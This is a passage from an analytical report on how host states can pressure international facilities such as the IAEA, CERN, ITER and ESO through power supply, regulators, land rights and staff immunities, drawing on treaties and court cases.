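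During a gas shortage, Austria would therefore have to give the IAEA the same priority as its own essential agencies, ahead of ordinary offices. The IAEA could still lose its supply if those agencies lost theirs. The duty falls on public authorities and extends only as far as their powers. If a private supplier cut the IAEA off over a disputed bill, Austria would have to use whatever legal powers it had over that supplier.

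A deliberate cut by the government would clearly breach Section 12. But the remedy is arbitration, which takes months, and the agency would be without power in the meantime. Such a cut is a real risk, since Israel has cut off utilities to premises of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

CERN needs far more electricity than an agency that mostly occupies offices. CERN's *Energy*, part of its environment report, puts its 2024 consumption at 1,290 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 147 megawatts. The Large Hadron Collider uses about 55 percent of CERN's electricity. CERN buys its electricity mainly from France, so a French decision to cut the supply could halt experiments on the Swiss side as well.

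In response to the 2022 energy crisis, CERN ran its accelerators 20 percent less in 2023 by extending the annual technical stop to 19 weeks, which saved about 70 gigawatt-hours. CERN used 1,096 gigawatt-hours that year. A technical fault also stopped the collider for a month, so the crisis explains only part of the difference in consumption between 2023 and 2024. Energy accounts for 5 to 10 percent of CERN's budget when the accelerators are running. A host state might therefore be able to shorten experiments by letting energy prices rise, without cutting the supply.

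CERN is using less electricity at the moment. Its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) set 29 June 2026 as the end of the collider's current run, followed by a long shutdown for upgrades. CERN uses roughly 470 gigawatt-hours in a shutdown year, judging by its own estimate that 140 gigawatt-hours is 30 percent of the total. It plans to stay within 1.5 terawatt-hours a year when the collider runs again from 2030 to 2033.

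CERN has also signed 15-year contracts for 140 gigawatt-hours of solar power a year, starting in 2027. They make its energy cleaner and its sources more varied, but they do not make CERN less dependent on France, because the solar plants are in the south of that country.

ITER will depend on a single national grid. In operation, it will need between 110 megawatts and, for 30-second peaks, 620 megawatts, according to ITER's *Power supply*. The power comes through a 400-kilovolt circuit that already served the neighboring Cadarache center of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. ITER's *Feeding the beast*, an older article, describes two separate lines that can back each other up and that branch from a line run by RTE, the French grid operator. The second line would help if a pylon fell, but not if RTE disconnected both on government orders.

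The equipment on ITER's side of the connection is more international. US ITER's *Steady State Electrical Network* (2026) describes the system that feeds everything except pulsed equipment such as the magnets' power supplies. The system has a capacity of 120 megawatts, about 80 percent of which will go to cooling water and cryogenics. The United States contributed 75 percent of the hardware, apart from cables and emergency power, but the network still depends on France for its current. A large AI cluster would depend on its grid connection in the same way.

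### Inspectors and firefighters at CERN

CERN's 2010 agreement with its two host states on radiation and safety shows how a government can inspect premises that its officials may not enter without consent. Before that, CERN followed different safety arrangements on each side of the border. When CERN asked its governing council to approve the agreement, it said this made little sense for accelerators that are technically a single installation (CERN 2010).

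Under the final text of the agreement, published by the Swiss Federal Council, CERN writes its own safety rules and submits them to the French and Swiss authorities. The authorities certify in writing that the rules protect people as well as national regulations would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. The three sides meet at least twice a year and agree on the dates and subjects of coming inspections, which the agreement calls visits. Extra visits are possible "if circumstances so dictate", in the words of the English draft.

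After each visit the inspectors send a letter with any observations and requests, and CERN has to respond. The agreement does not let them order a repair or impose a fine. Unresolved disputes go to the president of CERN's council and then, if necessary, to a single arbitrator. The hosts therefore get regular access while CERN keeps its right to refuse entry.

The hosts have more influence over what enters and leaves the site. CERN may move radioactive material freely inside its fence, but it needs a permit from the authorities to import or export any. France and Switzerland take its radioactive waste into their national disposal systems. If both refused to take more, CERN would have to store the waste itself and might eventually have to run its accelerators less. Any party can leave the agreement on three years' notice.

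A separate 2016 agreement, which the Swiss Federal Council also published, covers emergencies. CERN decides how serious an emergency is and can call in the French or Swiss services. The services can also intervene without being asked after a serious accident, a fire or a similar event that requires immediate measures and endangers people or the security of a host state. The Director-General's consent then counts as given, and CERN must be told at once.

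CERN normally commands the operation. A host can take over if it considers its own security at risk, or for any other reason as long as it promptly tells CERN the reason. But the host must then consult CERN on its methods and take CERN's advice into account.

In practice, outside services seldom come to CERN. The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres* (2018), a French government bill on rescue at the site, reports that CERN's own fire and rescue service of 57 people handles almost every incident. Firefighters from Ain, the neighboring French department, came about five times a year, and in 2017 they came four times, three times to help with a fire and once with pollution-control equipment.

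For decades, the host states' rescue services had no specific legal basis for entering CERN's site, and CERN asked for one in 2013. Goodwill had been enough until then. But with only 57 people in its own rescue service, compared with more than 3,000 professional and volunteer firefighters in Ain, CERN would need its host states' help in a major fire.

### The French regulator's hold on ITER

ITER accepted much closer supervision than CERN did, because French nuclear safety law applies on ITER's site. According to ITER, a 2010 protocol also lets in French labor inspectors. On 29 October 2025, inspectors from France's nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), toured the assembly hall and two levels of the main building while checking how ITER supervises its contractors. The visit was one of five inspections that year, the low end of the range that France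 and ITER originally agreed on.

A condition that ASNR's predecessor, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), imposed in November 2013 has affected ITER more than inspections have. Under this condition, known as a hold point, ITER may not assemble its tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which magnets will confine the hot fuel, without the regulator's prior agreement. Perrier (2022), who was ITER's own head of safety and quality, describes hold points in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as a customary part of oversight that ASN applied to ITER as it would to any other nuclear installation.

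ITER asked for the agreement on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the file. A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) sent ITER a letter refusing to lift the hold. ITER expected more neutron radiation over the machine's life than the design maximum, and its radiation maps did not prove that workers in adjoining rooms would be safe.

ASN was also worried about the weight on the concrete slab under the tokamak. In 2014 it had let ITER pour the slab on the condition that ITER later show it could carry the equipment. By 2022 ITER had still not settled the design of its heavy radiation shields. Its model of the building also left out existing defects, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the fuel, had arrived with the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work. ASN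 urged ITER not to do anything to the sectors that would be hard to reverse.

Perrier interpreted the hold as a ban on welding the first two sectors together, an irreversible step. ITER could still lower them into the assembly pit, and at that point the schedule had not been delayed. He hoped to send ASN the main answers by mid-2022. ITER put the first sector into the pit that May but had to remove it for repair, according to ASN's report for 2023.

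The defects were more serious than Perrier had suggested. In World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, ITER explained that the misshapen joints would have obstructed its automated welding tools. Corrosion had also damaged the thermal shields' cooling pipes, and the shields had to be removed with the sector. ITER could not have welded the vessel in 2023 even with ASN's permission, so the regulator was not the only cause of the delay.

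ASN had asked for a new file with a finalized design, and it repeated the request in its report for 2022. By its report for 2024, it expected the new application in 2026. ITER had trouble proving that the machine would be safe over its whole life, and proposed to make the case in stages, using what it learned in each phase of operation to justify the next.

The hold was still in force when ASNR published its report on 2025. Three of the nine sectors were in the pit by the end of that year, and ITER planned to apply for permission to assemble the vessel in 2026.

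ITER's relations with the regulator have not been hostile. In April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vessel from French and European pressure-equipment rules, as ITER had asked, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Assembly has also sped up. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported on 31 July that the sixth sector module was in the pit, almost six months ahead of schedule, and that the last would follow in about a year. But more than four years after ASN's letter, ITER had not begun welding the sectors together, which was the step the letter concerned. Twelve robots will have to join the nine sectors without distorting the steel ring, according to Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026).

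ASN had good technical reasons, and later repairs largely confirmed its doubts about the sectors. But the case also shows how easily a host can stop such a project. The ban had existed since 2013, so ASN only had to withhold its agreement. A government with bad motives could do the same, and ITER would have to prove that a refusal on technical grounds was really political.

### Land, money and the hosts' good behavior

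France has also used its powers over property on CERN's behalf. It declared by decree that acquiring land to lease to CERN was a matter of urgent public utility, which allows the state to take land from owners who will not sell. The challenge in *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990) raised the questions of whether France first had to amend its agreements with CERN and whether the studies of the environmental effects of a planned underground installation were adequate.

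CERN had no power to take the land, so its expansion depended on a French decree, which French courts could review. France could have blocked the expansion by not issuing the decree. The ban on expropriating CERN's property would not have prevented this, because the land was not yet CERN's.

Both countries had financial reasons to treat CERN well. The French bill of 2018 estimated that CERN brought about €500 million a year into France, three to four times what France paid toward its budget. The Swiss government reported in 2012 that Swiss companies received contracts worth more than double Switzerland's contribution. The two states would probably have treated CERN well even under much weaker treaties, so their record is poor evidence of how well the treaties would protect the site from a host that wanted to close it or take its equipment. That host would also control the power supply, the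 permits and the access roads, and could stop the work without entering the site.

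## Staff who are citizens of the host state

A government that wants something from an inviolable building can pressure the people who work there instead of entering it or cutting off its electricity. The ban on entry does not cover them once they go home, and some of them know the passwords or how to run the machines. Those who are citizens of the host state usually have their families and savings there as well, and no foreign government will complain on their behalf.

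Support staff are especially likely to be citizens of the host state. According to the IAEA recruitment notice *Pipeline*, the agency fills its General Service posts, which include administrative assistants, only from people who already live legally in Austria. Its annual count of staff by nationality, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), covers only the Professional and higher grades, so it leaves out the group that probably includes the most Austrians.

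### Official acts and private life

Most staff have only functional immunity, which covers official acts. It did not protect Coumatos, the UN clerk, from trial for theft. Section 38(a) of the IAEA's agreement with Austria gives officials immunity for what they say and write in their jobs, and they keep it after leaving. If an IAEA analyst reports that a government has hidden uranium, nobody can sue her for it in Vienna, even after she retires. The CERN Protocol of 2004 gives CERN's personnel similar protection but excludes motor accidents and traffic offences, so someone hit by a CERN driver on official business can sue the driver.

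Senior staff have much more protection. The IAEA's Director General has the status of an ambassador, as does a deputy who is standing in. Officials at the senior professional grade P-5 and above have the status of embassy staff of comparable rank. Diplomats have wide immunity in their private lives too, and the police may not arrest them. At CERN, the Protocol gives diplomatic status only to the Director-General.

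Diplomatic immunity can cover a family member's private debts. The wife of a senior CERN official, who had separated from him, owed her lawyer for work on their matrimonial proceedings, and she claimed immunity when the lawyer tried to enforce the debt in November 1964. The federal justice department certified that the husband was immune under CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland, and in the *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* (1964), the Cantonal Supervisory Authority of Geneva held that his immunity extended to her. The demand for payment was valid because an earlier waiver covered it, but the lawyer could not enforce it until CERN decided whether to lift her immunity for that as well.

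The lowest-paid staff may have no immunity. The IAEA agreement does not count locally recruited staff who are paid by the hour as officials. The UN has made the same exclusion since 1946, according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). These workers are very often host nationals, and some have keys to the premises.

### What host nationals lose and keep

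Under Article 10(3) of the CERN Protocol, a state may deny several privileges to its own nationals and to people who were already permanent residents when they took up their duties. It need not let them import furniture duty-free, exempt them from immigration formalities, help them leave in an international crisis or give them the usual customs and currency privileges. These privileges matter little to people who already live in the state. The state must still respect their immunity for official acts and the inviolability of their official documents, and it may not tax their CERN salaries.

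Article 12 of the Protocol lets a state withhold diplomatic status from a Director-General who is its own national, leaving them with only the immunity that other staff have in that country. This rule may not determine the Director-General's status in Geneva, because CERN's host agreements take precedence over the Protocol.

Austrians at the IAEA have a less certain position. Under Section 48(c), Austrian citizens, and stateless people living in Austria, have the agreement's privileges and immunities only "to the extent recognized by international law as accepted by the Government". The section then lists provisions that apply to them regardless, which cover social security, national service and tax exemption for IAEA salaries. Immunity for official acts is not on the list, so an Austrian official's most important protection depends partly on what Austria accepts. The section does not apply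 to foreign permanent residents, such as a German official who has lived in Vienna for thirty years.

Austria could not simply stop accepting the rule. The agency could take the dispute to arbitration and point to Austria's past conduct, and immunity against one's own state has strong support in international law, as the cases below show. But the agency would have to argue the point for an Austrian employee, which it would not need to do for a foreign one.

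Section 38(g) exempts foreign officials from national service in Austria. Austrian officials are exempt only if their duties have put them on a list that the Director General draws up and the government must approve. Austria may call up the others, but if the Director General asks, it must grant temporary deferments "as may be necessary to avoid interruption of the essential work of the IAEA". Such a deferment could keep a reactor specialist at work during an inspection, but the section does not specify who judges what is necessary.

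### Immunity against one's own government

In the 1980s Romania claimed that a UN expert had almost no protection from his own government while he was at home. The Romanian Dumitru Mazilu sat on a UN human rights sub-commission, which in 1985 asked him to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at its 1987 session, and Romania reported that he had had a heart attack. In letters that reached the UN, Mazilu wrote that the authorities had forced him to retire from his government posts, refused him a travel permit and asked him to give up the report, and that he and his family were under strong pressure. Telegrams inviting him to Geneva did not arrive, and the UN's office in Bucharest could not find him. Romania maintained that he was ill and that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

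Romania argued that an expert's immunities begin only when he leaves on a journey for the UN, and that at home he is protected only for what he actually says or does for his mission. The UN asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a ruling on a legal question that binds no one unless a treaty makes it binding.

The International Court of Justice rejected Romania's view in its *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* (1989), holding that experts can rely on their immunities against their own state unless it has made a valid reservation. It reasoned that the General Convention denies governments' delegates immunity against their own state but makes no such exception for UN officials or experts. The Court explained that delegates represent their governments, whereas officials and experts have to be independent of every state, including their own. Several states, among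 them Canada, Turkey, Mexico and the United States, the UN's main host, had also entered reservations about their own nationals or residents when they joined the Convention, which would have been unnecessary if it already excluded those people.

A state that plans to host an organization can make such a reservation, or ask for a clause like Section 48(c), before it signs. The other members should look for these clauses, which tend to appear among the general provisions near the end.

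The ruling could do little for Mazilu. Romania had refused to accept the Convention's clause that makes such opinions decisive, and its government fell in a revolution a week after the ruling, so nobody learned whether it would have complied. The UN had already published a report by him that July.

### Who decides whether an act was official

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine published an interview in which he commented on lawsuits in Malaysian courts. Companies and lawyers filed four defamation suits against him in Malaysia, seeking a total of 280 million ringgit, about $112 million. Malaysia accepted that he had immunity for official acts. The dispute was over who could decide whether the interview was an official act.

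The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. Malaysia's foreign minister then filed a certificate that repeated the general rule but left out the Secretary-General's finding, although UN lawyers had objected to the draft. The trial judge treated the finding as only an opinion, with little value as evidence, and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs and to file a defense within 14 days.

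Under the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the Secretary-General's finding that immunity applies creates a presumption, which national courts can set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The UN had asked for a ruling that the Secretary-General alone could decide, but the court did not go that far. The government must pass the finding on to its courts, and they must decide on immunity before anything else. Malaysia had done neither. It also had to make sure that the rapporteur, Cumaraswamy, did not bear the costs.

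The presumption is nearly as useful to an organization as exclusive authority, since the Court gave no example of a compelling reason to set it aside. In its 2025 opinion, the Court applied the presumption to UN officials as well as experts, and added that a member state has no right to revoke immunity unilaterally.

Malaysia had accepted the clause that Romania refused, so the 1999 opinion bound it, but the suits still ended slowly. A Kuala Lumpur court struck out one in July 2000, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000). The last plaintiff did not apply to withdraw until two years after the opinion, as Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn* reported. Cumaraswamy won completely, but he spent more than five years after the interview dealing with the consequences,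 even though Malaysia argued its case in court and accepted the result.

The two opinions interpret the General Convention, which covers the UN. The IAEA and CERN have their own agreements, which send disputes to arbitration instead of the International Court of Justice. Arbitrators would probably give a Director-General's finding similar weight, because the same reasons apply, but neither agreement contains the presumption.

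### Waiver

An organization can waive, or lift, a person's immunity in a particular case. Section 40 of the IAEA agreement gives the agency the same duty to waive immunity that CERN has under its Swiss agreement. The IAEA's Director General decides whether to waive it, consulting the Board of Governors where appropriate, and the Board decides in the Director General's own case. CERN's Protocol divides the decision in much the same way, with its Council in place of the Board.

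Immunity exists for the organization's benefit, so the employee cannot give it up. If the police persuade a technician to sign a waiver of her immunity, the waiver has no legal effect. Under the IAEA agreement, she must also report to the Director General immediately when a question of immunity arises.

Organizations sometimes refuse to waive immunity. In March 2019 Malaysian prosecutors charged a former director of an international arbitration center in Kuala Lumpur with criminal breach of trust over 1.01 million ringgit of the center's money. The foreign ministry asked AALCO, the Asian and African intergovernmental body responsible for the center, to waive his immunity. AALCO's secretary-general refused, and the High Court held that his immunity protected him from prosecution, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-arbitration centre director enjoys immunity from prosecution, court rules*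 (2019). The Edge Malaysia reports that the Federal Court later agreed and that the charges were dropped.

A refusal like this may look bad to the public, and a government may understandably resent it when the alleged victim is the organization itself. The opposite risk, which gets less attention, is that a host could threaten to hold up visas or building permits until the organization lifted an employee's immunity. The treaties' only safeguard against a weak Director-General giving way is that a waiver must not harm the organization's interests.

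### When staff sue the organization

Staff sometimes ask the host state's courts to intervene. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British systems programmers, worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany, under contracts with outside firms. When the work ended in 1990, they sued the agency in a German labor court, arguing that German law on temporary staff had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and its council refused to waive it. The German courts dismissed the case.

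In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether granting the agency immunity violated the two men's right of access to a court. The judges accepted that immunity protects organizations from "unilateral interference by individual governments", but an important factor for them was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The men did, because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out. The judges unanimously found no violation.

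Courts in several European countries have since applied the test to refuse immunity to organizations that lacked a good alternative to national courts. CERN's Protocol sends staff disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, or a similar body, which should satisfy the test. An organization without an independent tribunal gives the host's judges a respectable reason to examine how it treats its staff. The host state may press the same point, as Chile did in its disputes with the European Southern Observatory over the observatory's Chilean staff.

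### An order to hand over passwords

Suppose an Austrian citizen runs the servers where the IAEA stores its inspectors' findings. Officers come to her home with an order, under an Austrian security law, to hand over the administrator passwords.

The officers have not breached the inviolability of the agency's seat, because they have not entered it, but several other rules protect the passwords. If she has written them in a notebook for work, the notebook is part of the agency's inviolable archives, even in her flat. Her work laptop is agency property, so the officers may not search it. If she tells them the passwords and they log in from a police station, they interfere with the agency's property and probably intercept its communications, which Section 15 forbids. These protections belong to the IAEA, so her nationality does not weaken them.

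The Austrian administrator's personal protection is weaker. If Austria prosecutes her for refusing an order to disclose the passwords, the Director General can declare that she was keeping them secret as part of her job, and her immunity for official acts should then end the case. Austria might answer that she had a duty as a citizen to obey, but this argument is poor because she knows the passwords only through her work. It might also argue, relying on Section 48(c), that it does not accept this immunity for Austrians, and arbitrators could need many months to reject that argument. A French or Swiss administrator at CERN has clearer immunity, but the host state could invoke its security clause.

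She also has no general protection from arrest. Section 42 of the IAEA agreement gives visiting experts immunity from arrest or detention so far as their work requires it, but Section 38 contains no such clause for ordinary staff. Austria may arrest her for drunk driving or tax fraud, though not for an official act. If such a charge were a pretext, the agency would struggle to show it.

Most of the pressure a government could put on an administrator who is its own citizen would never lead to a legal case. Officials could open a tax audit of her husband's business, or mention that her brother's job at a ministry was under review. They could call her up for military service if her name was not on the approved list. They could also appeal to her patriotism, which is easy and breaks no rule if they only ask. The agreement obliges Austria to respect the agency's independence, but the agency can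 complain only about pressure it knows of, and an administrator who gives in has a strong reason to hide it.

A foreign colleague could resign and go home, where Austria would have little hold over him, but an Austrian employee would have to leave her own country, and her relatives would probably stay. Some governments use open coercion, as the detention of UN staff in Yemen shows. The agency can reduce the danger by requiring two administrators of different nationalities to approve any access to the servers, and by changing the passwords as soon as either of them reports a visit from the authorities.

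## The European Southern Observatory's disputes in Chile

Chile has hosted the European Southern Observatory (ESO) since 1963 without joining it, whereas Switzerland, France and Austria all have a say in the organizations they host. Five European governments founded ESO in 1962 to study the southern sky, and it now has 16 members. Its headquarters are near Munich, but its telescopes stand on mountains in Chile's Atacama Desert, where the nights are exceptionally dark and clear. ESO could not easily move a finished telescope if its relations with Chile deteriorated.

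### Borrowed immunities

Article IV of the 1963 agreement between Chile and ESO gives ESO the immunities that Chile had granted in 1953 to the UN Economic Commission for Latin America (ECLA), which is based in Santiago. The 1963 agreement has no inviolability clause of its own, but the 1953 agreement makes ECLA's headquarters inviolable. In nearly the same words as the General Convention, it also protects ECLA's property from requisition, expropriation and other interference, including by courts.

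This shortcut left some doubt about which places Chile had to respect. The 1953 agreement defines ECLA's headquarters as the premises it occupies, and ESO's agreement uses the same definition in its article on disputes, so telescopes should count as well as offices. But the 1963 agreement was for "an Astronomical Observatory", which ESO built at La Silla, in the southern Atacama. ESO wanted to know whether a second site would have the same protection, and in an exchange of notes in 1983 and 1984 the Chilean government agreed that it would.

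The agreement was also weak because either side could end it on twelve months' notice, which is very little time for an organization that has built an observatory.

### Under the military government

Chile's military government, which seized power in 1973 and ruled until 1990, gave ESO its second site. *Gobierno Firmó Nuevo Acuerdo con la ESO*, a file of Chilean government papers, mostly from 1993, includes a Foreign Ministry review of relations with ESO. The review lists a tax exemption from 1985 and a grant of 725 square kilometers around Cerro Paranal, a mountain about 130 kilometers south of Antofagasta. ESO dates the grant to October 1988. The land was given on condition that ESO start building its Very Large Telescope (VLT), a set of four linked 8.2-meter telescopes, within five years. The review also lists problems going back to ESO's first years in Chile, but no raid or seizure.

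The regime's good behavior is poor evidence that the treaty restrained it, since nothing suggests that it wanted the telescopes for itself. Its gift of the land also caused trouble later, because it had registered the land as state property in 1977 and a Chilean family claimed to own the summit already.

### What Chileans wanted from ESO

After the return to elected government, Chilean astronomers, ESO's Chilean employees and members of Congress all pressed for changes to the 1963 terms.

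In November 1991 Chile's foreign ministry asked ESO to guarantee Chilean astronomers a share of the time on all its telescopes, rising to 10 percent after ten years (Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores de Chile, 1991). It argued that Chile deserved reciprocity for the many benefits and donations it had given ESO, that American observatories in Chile already guaranteed access, and that the country now had astronomers of international standing who could use the time well. The timing suited the ministry, which held that ESO needed a new agreement for Paranal. That position was hard to reconcile with the note of 1984, as the ministry conceded in its own review.

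ESO (1993) replied that Chileans had competed for observing time on the same terms as astronomers from its member states since the late 1960s, although Chile paid nothing toward the budget. It had also given them computers and books. ESO suggested that Chile become a member, but Chilean officials rejected the idea because joining would be expensive and would secure only about 3 percent of the observing time.

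The labor dispute was more bitter. ESO employed 152 local staff under rules that it wrote and could change without their agreement. Staff could appeal to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Geneva, but only as individuals, and the tribunal applied ESO's rules. This process did not help employees who wanted to bargain collectively.

In July 1992 the staff formed a union under Chilean law. ESO refused to recognize it, arguing that an international organization regulates its own staff relations and that ESO already recognized a staff association. Early in 1993 ESO suspended the union's president and treasurer, who had repeatedly attacked it in the press. Among other things, they had accused ESO of offering Chile membership the way colonial powers once offered natives mirrors in exchange for treasure.

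The employees answered in an open letter to ESO's Director General. They wrote that the two men had acted on the instructions of the whole assembly, so a fair punishment would have applied to every worker, and they described some managers' attitude as "una intransigencia casi enfermiza", an almost sickly intransigence. The Chilean government recognized the employees' right to a union but accepted that ESO's immunity kept it from enforcing Chilean labor law at the observatory, so nobody in Chile could enforce that right.

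On 11 May 1993 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, approved a report that strongly criticized ESO. The deputies asked the government to renegotiate the treaty and raised the possibility of revoking it. ESO called revocation "an extreme precedent", but the 1963 text plainly allowed it.

### The Latorre family's claim to Paranal

In the same months the descendants of Admiral Juan José Latorre sued the Chilean state and ESO. They claimed about 22 square kilometers of the donated land, including the peak, saying the state had given this area to the admiral for his services in the wars of the late nineteenth century. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the heirs argued that the law behind the 1977 registration required the state to exclude private property, and that it had not done so. Two companies filed similar suits.

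ESO refused to take part in the case. In June 1993 it told the Foreign Ministry that it would invoke its immunity. It also said that it wanted an assurance that the telescope could stay before it spent more money or continued the talks about a new agreement. It had already spent $10 million at the site. The ministry answered two days later that a lawsuit over part of the land was no reason to delay the talks.

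If the heirs were right that the state had never owned the summit, the state could not have given it to ESO, which would have weakened ESO's protection against the taking of property. Inviolability was a stronger defense because it does not depend on who owns the land. On that view, the heirs could win compensation from the state but could not have bailiffs remove ESO from the mountain. ESO took much the same position in a statement of February 1995, describing past ownership as an internal Chilean matter and accepting the family's right to go to court. The family could fairly object that it wanted its land back, and that ESO's immunity would leave it with only a claim for money.

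The heirs first stopped the work by acting against ESO's building contractor, which had no immunity. ESO's *"Clouds" Above Paranal* (1994) reports that the judge of Taltal, the nearest town, came to the mountain on 23 March 1994 and ordered the firm to shut down. He revoked the order on 15 April. Five days later the Supreme Court voted 10 to 4 against sending a special judge to investigate, and ESO concluded that the Chilean courts had come to accept its status.

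On 30 January 1995, a chamber of Chile's Supreme Court issued a preliminary decision that seemed to order a halt to construction of the Very Large Telescope (VLT). By then ESO had committed about 70 percent of the telescope's expected cost of 570 million German marks.

The Chilean government sided with ESO, and its foreign minister publicly defended ESO's immunity on 17 February. A legal memorandum published by the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory lists the inviolability of ESO's astronomical sites among the organization's privileges, citing a Chilean ministry paper of 20 February.

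On 30 March 1995 a court official and officers of the Carabineros, Chile's national police, nevertheless forced their way onto the premises at Paranal. According to ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995), they were carrying out an order that a court in Antofagasta had made ten days earlier and the Supreme Court had decided to enforce. The order stopped work on the VLT, required an assessment of what had already been built, and provided that anything ESO built after that would be destroyed at ESO's expense.

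Inviolability forbids this kind of entry, and ESO had warned the officials of its status at the time. The 1963 agreement makes the government ultimately responsible for the obligations of all Chilean authorities, so Chile could not use the independence of its judges to excuse the breach. But that responsibility did not let the government overrule the judges, so an organization can have the support of the host's ministers and still face entry by the police.

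### What the 1995 agreement settled

Nineteen days after the forced entry, on 18 April 1995, Chile and ESO signed an agreement that amended the 1963 treaty. Chile had been asking for changes since 1991, and negotiators had initialed a draft late in 1994, so the forced entry did not produce the agreement's main terms. ESO made concessions on telescope time during the bargaining.

| Proposal | Time for Chileans at La Silla | Time for Chileans on the VLT |
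|---|---|---|
| Chile's request, November 1991 | 10% after ten years | 10% after ten years |
| ESO's offer, April 1993 | Up to 5% within 15 years | 1% after five years, 2% at most after ten |
| Chile's counterproposal, April 1993 | Up to 10% from 1995 | Up to 8% within ten years |
| Agreement of April 1995 | Up to 10% | Up to 10%, built up over five years |

Chile thus got more time on the VLT, and got it sooner, than it had asked for two years earlier, although at least half of that time had to go to joint projects with astronomers from ESO's member states. ESO calculated that the VLT quota equalled 40 percent of the time on one of the four telescopes and that ESO would bear the whole cost.

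ESO's referees grade proposals from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (useless). A Chilean proposal that scores better than 3 ("sound") gets time until the quota is full, even if ESO has to turn away stronger European ones. Chileans can win more time in open competition, with no upper limit. The agreement also gave them full seats on ESO's scientific committees.

ESO agreed to bring its rules for local staff into line with the principles of Chilean labor law, including freedom of association and collective bargaining. A government-nominated expert takes part in the revision, and ESO cannot later change the revised parts without Chile's consent. If neither ESO's internal appeals nor the Geneva tribunal can resolve a dispute, it goes to three arbitrators. Chile names one, ESO names another, and those two choose the third. The employees gained much of what they had wanted, but they still could not sue ESO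 in a Chilean court.

ESO also gained protections in return for its concessions. The agreement states that ESO's immunities cover all its present and future property in Chile, which removed the doubt about Paranal. Either side must now give three years' notice to end the treaty, instead of one. If the treaty ends for a reason attributable to Chile, Chile must compensate ESO for its buildings and fixed installations. If the two cannot agree on the sum, arbitrators set a fair one that allows for depreciation. This clause is valuable to the owner of an immovable facility because the host must pay compensation even if it ends the treaty lawfully.

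Chile made a weaker promise about the land, undertaking to make "all efforts within its competence", in conformity with its own constitution, to secure ESO's peaceful possession. Austria's duty to the IAEA is considerably stronger, because Austria must do whatever is necessary to keep the agency from losing its seat.

ESO had some leverage too, because it had not yet installed any of the four telescopes on the mountain. A threat to leave would have been much less believable a few years later, with the telescopes in place. The day after the signing, its Council, on which the member states sit, set up a group to look for other places for one telescope or for the whole project. ESO (1995) also listed customs clearance and the accreditation of staff among the problems still impeding its work. By June the Council was more optimistic and told the management to continue at Paranal, according to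 a further ESO statement. But it kept the study of other sites going, was still waiting for formal confirmation that the land case was over, and remained worried about whether Chilean judges would recognize ESO's immunities.

The Chilean Congress approved the agreement in 1996, and the government promulgated it that December (Gobierno de Chile, 1996). ESO kept the immunity Chile had promised in 1963, despite one serious breach. To keep it on terms that Chileans would support, ESO had to give Chile telescope time and a share of control over ESO's staff rules. ESO is still making concessions, as its joint committee with Chile announced the winners of another national call for projects in 2026 (ESO, 2026).

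### An industrial neighbor

The next threat to Paranal came from outside the observatory's grounds. In December 2024 AES Andes, a subsidiary of the American company AES, applied for environmental approval of INNA, a nearby complex that would use renewable energy to make hydrogen and ammonia. It would have cost $10 billion, according to Columbia Gorge News. The Max Planck Society's *Large observatory in Chile no longer threatened by industrial plant* describes a plan for a port, factories and thousands of power generators on more than 3,000 hectares. The project could have increased light pollution at the observatory by up to 35 percent and caused tiny vibrations that would disturb the telescopes. ESO also expected dust and more turbulent air, and called the damage irreversible.

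ESO's immunity was not relevant to the INNA dispute, because no official would have entered its premises or taken its property, and a company building on other land owes ESO nothing under the treaty. The rule that applied was Article Eight of the 1995 agreement, which requires Chile and ESO to take "all necessary measures within their competence" to protect the astronomical quality of the sites. If Chile had approved INNA, ESO could have taken a claim under that article to arbitration. But the article sets no limit on light or vibration, and the joint committee it creates can only make recommendations. A Chilean official could reasonably have replied that the country had also promised its citizens jobs and cleaner energy.

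Astronomers therefore had to persuade the Chilean public and government. In December 2025 nearly 30 of them, led by the Nobel laureate Reinhard Genzel, signed an open letter that asked for stronger protection while supporting green energy (MPE, *Nobel Laureate Reinhard Genzel Leads Global Astronomers' Urgent Call*). The letter, *Carta abierta proteccion Observatorio Paranal* (2025), calls the dark skies a natural heritage in which Chile rightly takes immense pride.

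AES Andes announced on 23 January 2026 that it was dropping INNA, and on 6 February it asked the authorities to withdraw the project from assessment. According to Physics World, the company said it preferred to concentrate on renewable energy and storage. The campaign may have influenced the decision, but the environmental authority never ruled, so the case set no precedent. ESO called for clear protection measures around observatories in *AES Andes announces cancellation of INNA, the industrial complex planned near Paranal* (2026).

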